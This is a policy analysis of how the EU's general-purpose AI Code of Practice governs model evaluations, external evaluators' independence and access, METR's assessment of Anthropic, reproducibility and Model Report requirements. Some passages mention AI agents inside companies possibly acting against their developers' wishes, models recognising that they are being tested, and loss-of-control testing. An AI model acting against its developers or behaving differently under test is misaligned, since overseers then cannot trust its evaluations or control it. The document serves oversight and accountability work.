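Harder tests are expensive to replace. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to time it would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

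Some abilities are also hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can check whether code works, but METR's researchers had to judge these designs themselves. A provider that tests only what a program can score might miss an improvement in the model's judgment.

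### Where to find the state of the art

No official list of state-of-the-art evaluations exists, but several documents offer some guidance. The July 2026 NAAIMES guide is the most detailed. The EU is one of the network's ten members, so the guide is some evidence of what the AI Office might expect, though it is not official guidance on the Code. Vanschoren's study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre covers safety benchmarks. It responds to the third draft of the Code and does not represent the Commission's position.

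In October 2026, the European Commission published two reports on parts of the final Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop at which the AI Office proposed a scoring system for outside testers.

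| Document | Guidance on the quality of evaluations | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES guide | Separate tasks for tuning and for final results, several attempts per task, error bars, full logs, checks on AI graders | Agents, red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of propensities, how to interpret results |
| Vanschoren's study | Standard procedures, protection against gaming, updates every six months | Detailed rules on sample sizes and elicitation |
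| European Commission report on Commitment 8 | Resources and responsibility for managing risk | How to run an evaluation |
| European Commission report on outside testers | Testers' qualifications and independence | Validity and elicitation |

A European harmonised standard would have more legal weight than any of these. But the standards bodies can take years to write one, so the EU uses a code of practice in the meantime, as interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains. According to the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

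The NAAIMES guide is specific enough to change how a provider works. It recommends dividing a test's tasks into three groups: two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Testers should not look at the last group until they have finished tuning. Otherwise they may find a prompt that suits those tasks and mistake the higher score for general ability.

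This advice is hard to follow with a small test. If a provider has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for the final result, a score of 30% on those 25 has a 95% confidence interval of about 12–48%. The guide describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each group matters more.

The guide also recommends reporting any signs that a model recognised a test, which the Code does not list among its examples of how to show external validity. But the guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. For agents, which are central to tests of hacking ability, it refers readers to other work, including the benchmark audit by Zhu and colleagues. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

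Vanschoren's study is more useful for showing where good tests are scarce. Vanschoren considered cybersecurity testing quite mature in 2025, but thought tests of harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Vanschoren recommended that the authorities update safety benchmarks about every six months. According to the study, METR's time horizon was then doubling about every seven months, so it would grow by about 80% between updates. At METR's latest rate, it would more than triple over the same period.

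The Commission does not appear to have published an interpretation of Appendix 3's rules on rigour and elicitation. Its report on Commitment 8 suggests that it might interpret them by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose of the rule and proportionality. The wording of Measure 3.2 would favour requiring the most advanced methods for every risk, while purpose and proportionality would favour allowing a cheaper test that answers the question.

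### Is there a frontier to compare with?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret even METR's well-known time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates it from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

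Nine days after METR's November report, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times METR had recorded. Including people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. A provider could reasonably ask how it can match the state of the art if the leading measure is this uncertain.

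But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A provider does not need to know the exact horizon to see that eight-hour tasks will soon be too easy. The Code also does not require it to find a single best method, since several can be at the forefront at the same time. It is often easier to recognise a method that has fallen behind, such as a saturated benchmark or a hacking test with a very small token budget.

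This reply is weaker for harmful manipulation and loss of control, where even the most advanced test may be poor. A provider that uses such a test may meet the duty to use state-of-the-art methods but not the Code's separate requirement of rigour. It should then allow a wider safety margin. The Code's recitals support this because they apply the precautionary principle to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available science.

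### Do companies set their own standard?

The companies that the Code regulates also influence what it requires, because best practice is by definition what providers accept, and the state of the art is whatever goes beyond it. If all providers accepted weak tests, a slightly better one might look like the state of the art.

The definition gives outsiders some influence, because the forefront of research includes work by universities, institutes and independent testers. A published method can be the state of the art even if every provider ignores it. METR's long tasks and AISI's work on token budgets both came from outside the providers.

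Outsiders have less influence over what they cannot see. If a company keeps a better test private, the AI Office may not know that other companies have fallen behind. Outsiders who do get access may still be unable to publish what they find. According to Newsroom America, METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic, released earlier in November, was heavily redacted.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that some of the companies' choices only look technical. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that refuses a task might be able to do it. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer. Better science can show how often each approach is wrong, but not which kind of error a company should prefer.

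Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such choices, and that the next version of the Code require every provider to explain its decision at each one. This would make providers easier to compare, although the AI Office would still have to judge whether each decision was sound. Without waiting for a new Code, the AI Office could ask all signatories for their Measure 10.1 justifications on the same few points, starting with how they score refusals. It could also issue guidance naming methods it considers outdated, since the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the Code in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act.

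## Independent external evaluators and the resources they need

A provider can choose a state-of-the-art hacking test and still get a misleading result if the people who run it know little about networks or have only a weekend. Appendix 3.4 of the Code therefore sets requirements for evaluation teams and the support the provider must give them. Appendix 3.5 also requires the provider to have qualified outsiders test the model, with the same kinds of support.

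### What evaluation teams need

Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A team that tests whether a model could help someone make a virus needs people who can get the most out of a model and people who have worked with viruses. Samwald and colleagues list three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
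- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft opposed such credentials partly because researchers in large companies may design an evaluation while security engineers run it. The final wording mostly resolves this objection, since a security engineer with three years' experience qualifies without a doctorate.

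The rest of Appendix 3.4 covers resources. Each of them supports one or more of the Code's other quality criteria:

| Requirement | What it includes | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | External validity, since experts can tell how realistic a test is |
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards | Elicitation |
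| Information | The model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past results | Internal validity, for example through checks for leaked answers |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Elicitation and internal validity |
| Computing power | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs | Elicitation and adequate sample sizes |
| Staff and engineering support | Enough people to run the tests and to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores | Internal validity |

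Testers especially need access to a version with few safeguards when they test for dangerous knowledge, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. A thief could do more harm with that version than with the public one, so the Code also requires providers to protect it during testing.

Twenty business days is four weeks, in which the team has to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. This seems reasonable for red-teaming or an existing benchmark. It is too short for a large human uplift study, as the participants' sessions alone took eight weeks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Four weeks can be barely enough even for an automated test. Testers who gave a model seven days per attempt, as MirrorCode does, could run only four attempts one after another, so they would need enough computing power to run many at once.

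The Code gives the 20 days as an example and does not specify which version of the model testers must have in that time. A provider that finishes training ten days before launch might offer an earlier version for the rest of the period. This could undermine the tests, because a model may improve substantially late in its development, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

### The duty to bring in outsiders

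The duty in Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately. A company that has hired a security firm to test its model's hacking ability must still find someone to test the model on biological weapons. For each risk, the provider has to:

1. Find evaluators with significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must have information security protocols and, if they will see confidential business information, agree to protect it.
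2. Check that they are independent of the provider.
3. Give them the access, information, time and other resources described in Appendix 3.4. Anyone who might reach the parameters of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up the model) must still pass a background check.
4. Let them work unobserved. The provider may not store or analyse what goes into and comes out of the tests without the evaluators' express permission.
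5. Describe in the Model Report what resources the evaluators had and whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model. The provider must also attach any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality allows.

The fourth step protects future tests as well as the current one, since a provider that kept the questions could train its next model on them. The fifth step lets a provider release a model against the evaluators' advice, as long as it explains how it reached its decision.

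Information security is a concern because evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for accessing public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

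Microsoft had opposed compulsory outside testing, arguing that the AI Act's Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that few outsiders were qualified, and that nobody had established how to tell whether their tests were valid. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside testing, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the provider lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

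The legal argument has some force against a rule for every company, but less against a code that companies sign voluntarily. The final Code also moved closer to Microsoft's position. Its two exemptions, for models that are similarly safe or safer and for failed searches for evaluators, resemble the first and third of Microsoft's conditions. The drafters did not adopt the second, so a provider with excellent in-house testers still needs outside evaluators. This makes sense if outside testing is also meant to guard against a company's interest in a reassuring result, which expertise does not remove.

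### The exemption for similar models

A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its new model is similarly safe or safer than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

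The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the provider does not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the provider knows of no other difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk.

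Suppose a provider has fully assessed its flagship model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. On a set of hacking tasks, the flagship scores 61% and the new model 54%. With 400 tasks for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the flagship's lead runs from about 0 to 14 points, so the new model is probably no better at hacking. With only 100 tasks each, the interval would run from a 7-point lead for the new model to a 21-point lead for the flagship, and the provider would have a weak claim to the exemption.

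Suppose the new model can also hold live voice conversations, which the flagship cannot. A fraudster could use it to call thousands of voters. This is a materially different scenario for harmful manipulation, so the provider must appoint outside evaluators for that risk, even if it is exempt from doing so for hacking.

For hacking, the provider must still identify the risk, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risk is acceptable and justify using the exemption in the Model Report. If the flagship later loses its status as a safe reference model, perhaps because criminals have used it in a major attack, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

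The exemption's main weakness is that it allows minor increases, which can add up. A provider could release six models in a row, each scoring one point higher than the last, and compare each only with the one before it. The sixth would score six points higher than the last model that external evaluators had tested. Appendix 2 does not clearly prevent this, because a model exempt from external testing has arguably still completed the full assessment and can serve as the next reference. The AI Office could prevent it by asking providers to compare each new model with the last one tested externally.

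### The exemption for a failed search

The second exemption is for providers that cannot find suitable evaluators. They must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators they identified.

A provider might need external evaluators to test its model for loss of control and receive applications from three organisations. The first earns most of its income from the provider, the second cannot securely handle a model version without safeguards, and the third has no experience of testing models. Because none is suitable, the provider can go ahead without external evaluators, but its own tests must still meet the rest of Appendix 3. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the next risk tier starts at a score of 50%, the model scores 40% and the usual safety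 margin is 5 points, the provider would normally place the model below that tier. Without external evaluation, it might double the margin to 10 points, which would bring the model up to the tier and require that tier's safeguards.

The Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be or what counts as "early". A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time to choose an evaluator or agree a contract. A provider that starts looking a month before launch has therefore started too late. A search can also fail because the provider offers little money or demands the right to suppress the results. The AI Office should ask to see the terms the provider offered before it accepts that no evaluator was available.

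A shortage of evaluators is also a weaker excuse than it was when Microsoft complained about it in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators the company works with, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. But shortages could easily continue for particular risks, because experts on viruses cannot fill a gap in manipulation testing, and several companies may want the same team in the same month.

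### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code creates a separate role for outsiders after release. It is easy to confuse with Appendix 3.5 because they share a number, but it belongs to the rules on monitoring a model once people are using it:

| | Appendix 3.5 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When | During the full assessment, which the provider must complete before release | After release |
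| How outsiders take part | The provider appoints them | They apply, and the provider selects them using criteria it has published |
| Access | Whatever the evaluation needs | The most capable public version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, both versions' reasoning |
| Publication | Subject to confidentiality terms | The provider can normally delay it for no more than 30 business days |
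| Retaliation by the provider | No specific rule | Prohibited, on five conditions |
| Exemptions | Similar models and failed searches | Similar models |

The provider must give this access free to an "adequate number" of evaluators, but it may let fewer of them use the version without safeguards. It may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, as long as they follow its published procedure for disclosing flaws and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. For example, it could not sue a university team that met these conditions, or close the team's accounts, for publishing an unfavourable result.

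Researchers had asked for such protection, often called a safe harbour, before the Code existed. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop agreed that outside evaluators needed more legal and technical protection. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed the Code's external evaluations but asked for more detailed guidance in future versions and robust safe harbours for tests before and after release.

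The Code's explicit ban on retaliation is in its measure on monitoring, and Appendix 3.5 contains nothing similar. An evaluator that tests a model before release has to rely mainly on its contract for protection, although it may know far more damaging things about the company than a researcher who tests the public version.

### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The Code does not specify how to measure an evaluator's expertise or independence. In June 2026, the AI Office invited organisations with experience of testing models, or a strong record of writing about how to govern them, to help develop requirements for both. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) covered evaluators that providers engage under the Code, but not experts the Commission appoints.

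The AI Office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July. There, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's October summary, evaluators should know the risk, have the skills to test for it and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October, and it describes the views in that report as subject to change.

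Scoring independence fits awkwardly with the Code's glossary, which says an independent evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. That definition seems to make independence a yes-or-no question. A score is more realistic because it allows for degrees. An evaluator with one former employee of the provider on its staff, for example, is less compromised than one whose director is negotiating a job there. But the AI Office should not let a high score for expertise make up for a low one for independence, because a team that the provider controls would fail the definition however well it tested the model.

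The European Commission describes the aim as developing and communicating "(parts of)" a scoring system, so the AI Office may keep some of it private. If providers did not know the criteria, they would find it harder to choose an acceptable evaluator and could more easily claim afterwards that they had acted in good faith. According to the Commission's November *Call for participants*, the AI Office is already using the July criteria as a baseline for its next workshop, on evaluators embedded in companies.

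### What counts as independence?

Evaluators have also been writing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce were early adopters. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code.

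The signatories want evaluators to control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. They also call for several evaluators at each company, access like that of senior staff, protection from retaliation, and publication with only limited and temporary redactions. Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how others define independence. But most of these conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

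In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left or hope to get. Scientific journals commonly look further back, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, whose checklist did not mention the former job.

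AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It does not forbid control by that company's competitors, though evaluators must disclose any stake a competitor holds. In November 2026, OpenAI named as one of its assessors the AI company Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence would probably make an evaluation too harsh rather than too lenient, which is less dangerous to the public but could be unfair to the provider.

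The Code's definition has some of the same weaknesses:

| Situation | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | The Code's definition |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator works for the provider now | The checklist asks about it | Not independent |
| The evaluator left the provider last year | The checklist does not ask | Not mentioned |
| The evaluator is negotiating a job with the provider | The checklist does not ask | Not mentioned, but might count as financial dependence |
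| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Disclosure required, but no ban | Covers dependence on the provider and its subsidiaries or associates, so probably allowed |

The definition requires "suitable conflict of interest policies", which the AI Office could interpret to cover former jobs, job offers and ties to competitors. Other fields have many such policies, and borrowing from them would be quicker than writing new ones.

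Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff and only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. The Code's definition does not mention friendships. In a field this small, a strict rule about them might exclude many of the people able to do the work.

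The best evidence in METR's defence is that it has publicly criticised Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to publish such criticism, but this does not rule out subtler influence, such as a habit of giving the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

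Even a fully independent evaluator can be of little use if the provider has it test the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, or protect companies more than people. It mentions a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Code partly guards against this by requiring outside evaluations to meet all of Appendix 3, including its rules on elicitation. But the provider still writes the risk scenarios, so it can limit outside evaluators, like its own testers, to scenarios with amateur attackers.

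### Can the provider pay its evaluators?

The Code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the provider, but it does not prohibit the provider from paying them. It also requires providers to give evaluators computing power and other resources, so the drafters cannot have meant to exclude everyone who receives something of value from the provider.

Two testing firms might each charge a fixed fee that does not depend on the result. The first earns €8 million a year from many clients, including €400,000 (5%) from the provider, and could carry on without the contract. The second earns €2 million a year, including €1.5 million (75%) from the provider. It would probably have to dismiss most of its staff if the provider went elsewhere, so it has a strong reason to keep the provider happy. Neither firm has agreed to sell a favourable result, but only the first can plausibly meet the Code's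 definition. The AI Office will have to decide where the limit lies between these two cases.

Banning payment that depends on the findings is necessary but not sufficient. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also calls for funding arrangements that make evaluators confident that they will still be funded after an unflattering report. A provider could pay in full before the tests start, or sign a multi-year contract that it cannot cancel because of the results.

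Evaluators that refuse payment can still have an incentive to please the companies they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR still needs Anthropic's consent to do another assessment. An evaluator whose reputation rests on special access to a few companies may be as reluctant to offend them as one they pay. Bak-Coleman counts this among the problems that AEF-1 cannot address. Evaluators may also receive money indirectly, from donors who hold stakes in AI companies. The Code's definition might not cover this, because it is unclear whether an investor in a provider counts as one of the provider's "associates".

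### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with good access. It concerned a risk source that the Code lists, a model's ability to automate AI research, but it differs from an evaluation under Appendix 3.5 because it did not test a single model before release. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. This is more than eleven weeks, nearly three times the Code's 20 business days. The METR team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

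METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It relied partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

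The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at that time was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

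No outsider could have found this discrepancy by testing the public model. But readers of the assessment cannot check most of its reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

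This is far better than silent redaction, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgment. That judgment is especially important because, as METR notes, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss of control is too immature for this kind of trust. Because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, evaluators cannot simply check a company's claims against a standard, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one.

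Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the underlying problem worse. But outside assessments do not always require such heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The additional redactions were not important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about this may be less useful to competitors than evidence about how a company speeds up its research.

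Information too sensitive to publish can still go to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential under the AI Act. But the Code requires providers to pass on external evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could keep part of a report from the AI Office as well as from the public. A provider and its evaluator can avoid this by agreeing in their contract that the AI Office may see the unredacted version.

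## Reproducibility and the records providers must supply

Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic have to take most of its reasoning on trust because they cannot repeat the work. Reproducibility, the last part of rigour, addresses this problem. Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility in the Code's glossary as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This lets other researchers and engineers check or improve on the results.

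Providers may show reproducibility by, for example:

- successful peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties
- securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of test data, code and documentation, as well as the test environment, computing environment and elicitation techniques
- using publicly available tools, technical standards and APIs (interfaces through which other people's software can query a model).

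A provider may rely on just one of these forms of evidence, although some are much stronger than others. Only a reproduction shows that someone else got the same result. Peer reviewers often read about a test without running it, and giving the AI Office the code proves little until someone runs it. Public tools are the weakest evidence because two teams can use the same tool with different settings.

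A reproducible result can still be wrong, since everyone who runs a faulty scoring program will get the same wrong score.

### Why repeated tests give different scores

The randomness in a model's answers makes its scores vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models in a total of 12 setups. They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each setup, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a single setup, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

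One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains a likely cause. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can be enough to change a word. A test result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

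AI graders add their own randomness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent behaved differently each time, and the grader wrote new marking criteria for every run.

Graders change between versions too. In *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental health benchmarks, newer GPT and Gemini models consistently gave lower scores than older versions had given the same responses. A provider that upgraded its grader between evaluating two models could therefore conclude that the second model was less dangerous when the grader was only stricter.

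The choice of test software can matter even more. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested one small model in three widely used software packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on a truthfulness benchmark and 22.7 points on a social bias benchmark. The packages measured different things under the same name. For example, one compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, while another compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D.

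Li and colleagues also varied the prompts, scoring and other settings within a single package. On each of the five benchmarks, some change of settings reversed the ranking of two models. On one benchmark, changing the settings produced all six possible rankings of three models. They tested small models on consumer hardware, so the effect may be weaker for the models the Code covers, but providers should not assume so.

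Moving a test to new software can also change the result by several points, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which routinely found benchmarks whose own reference solutions failed their tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official results with local reruns and found one case in which the official answers were blank and had therefore scored zero. In another, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same procedure. The final scores alone would not have shown why the results differed.

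### How close is consistent?

The Code requires "consistent" results, not identical ones, but does not specify how close they must be. The answer should depend on how much the score normally varies. If the standard deviation between runs is *s*, two single runs will differ by less than this amount about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √2 × *s*

Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of around 1.5 points, which gives a limit of about 4.2 points. A rerun that scored three points lower would therefore be consistent with the original. If both scores were averages of ten runs, the limit would fall to about 1.3 points, and the same three-point gap would suggest that something had changed.

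For the 95 tool-use tasks, the standard deviation was 5.4 points and the limit is 15 points. A provider whose test varied this much could call almost any rerun consistent. Its results would count as reproducible, but not closely enough to show which risk tier a model belongs in.

Harbor's developers take a sensible approach to such comparisons, running the old and new versions of a test with the same model, tools, prompts and settings, three times each by default, and reporting the average with its standard error. For a test as variable as the tool-use benchmark, three runs would still leave a limit of about 9 points, so a provider would need more runs. The provider should also state the expected variation before anyone attempts a reproduction, since it could otherwise choose a limit that fits the result.

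### Open methods and secret tests

Publishing everything would make an evaluation easiest to reproduce, but the answers to a hard virology test might help someone make a weapon, and published hacking tasks could end up in the next model's training data. The Code therefore allows secure, confidential release to the AI Office, although very few people can then repeat the test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that companies publish one example question from a test, with hazardous details removed if necessary. This would show readers what kind of knowledge the test measures and how hard it is, while keeping the other questions secret. Reed et al. accept third-party confirmation in place of details that a company withholds for security reasons.

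NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on biological evaluations (NTI, 2026). Its members discuss published approaches without operational details and draft voluntary reporting conventions. The group will not run or certify evaluations of particular models. It may help companies describe their tests in the same terms, but it cannot confirm that a result is right.

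External evaluators also have secrets to protect. The provider must give the AI Office samples from each relevant evaluation, but it needs the evaluators' permission to store data from their tests. The Code lets evaluators report their access and resources directly to the AI Office, but does not mention a similar route for samples. The provider and the evaluators can resolve this conflict in their contract, for instance by having the evaluators send the samples themselves.

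### What the Model Report must contain

Measures 7.3 and 7.4 set out most of what a Model Report must tell the AI Office about evaluations:

| Subject | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| Results | All results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks |
| Method | How testers ran and scored each evaluation, and what tasks it contained |
| Elicitation | How testers brought out the model's capabilities |
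| Comparisons | Scores against human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and test settings |
| Safeguards | A comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |
| Raw material | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular trajectories that materially affect the understanding of a risk |
| Resources | The access and other resources that internal and external testers had |
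| External evaluation | Evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality, and why the provider chose those evaluators or had none |

Smaller companies may give less detail. The deadlines depend on what prompted the report:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A new model goes on the market | By that time, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
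| The provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | It must complete the new assessment and update before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines the case for the model's safety | Within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware of it |
| Six months pass for one of the provider's most capable models | An updated report, unless an exception applies |
| The provider approves an update | The AI Office must have access within five business days, or up to 15 business days later on the same conditions as for a new model |

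The interim report does not need to include the random samples.

Under Measure 10.1, providers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. They must give it to the AI Office on request, along with their key decisions and the justifications for their methods.

This measure does not expressly require providers to keep the test code, the computing environment or the exact versions of the model and grader. Without these, a test may be impossible to run after a few years, even if the provider has an excellent description of it. *CARE-MH* recommends preserving grader versions, settings and full configurations alongside the test data. A provider that wants to show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its code and environments will have to keep similar records.

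### What the public sees

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and not for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but providers may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish any samples.

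A gap in a public report is weak evidence that a provider has broken a commitment, because the missing detail may be in the confidential version. Outsiders who read only the public version can also miss something important, as METR found when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

### What five samples reveal

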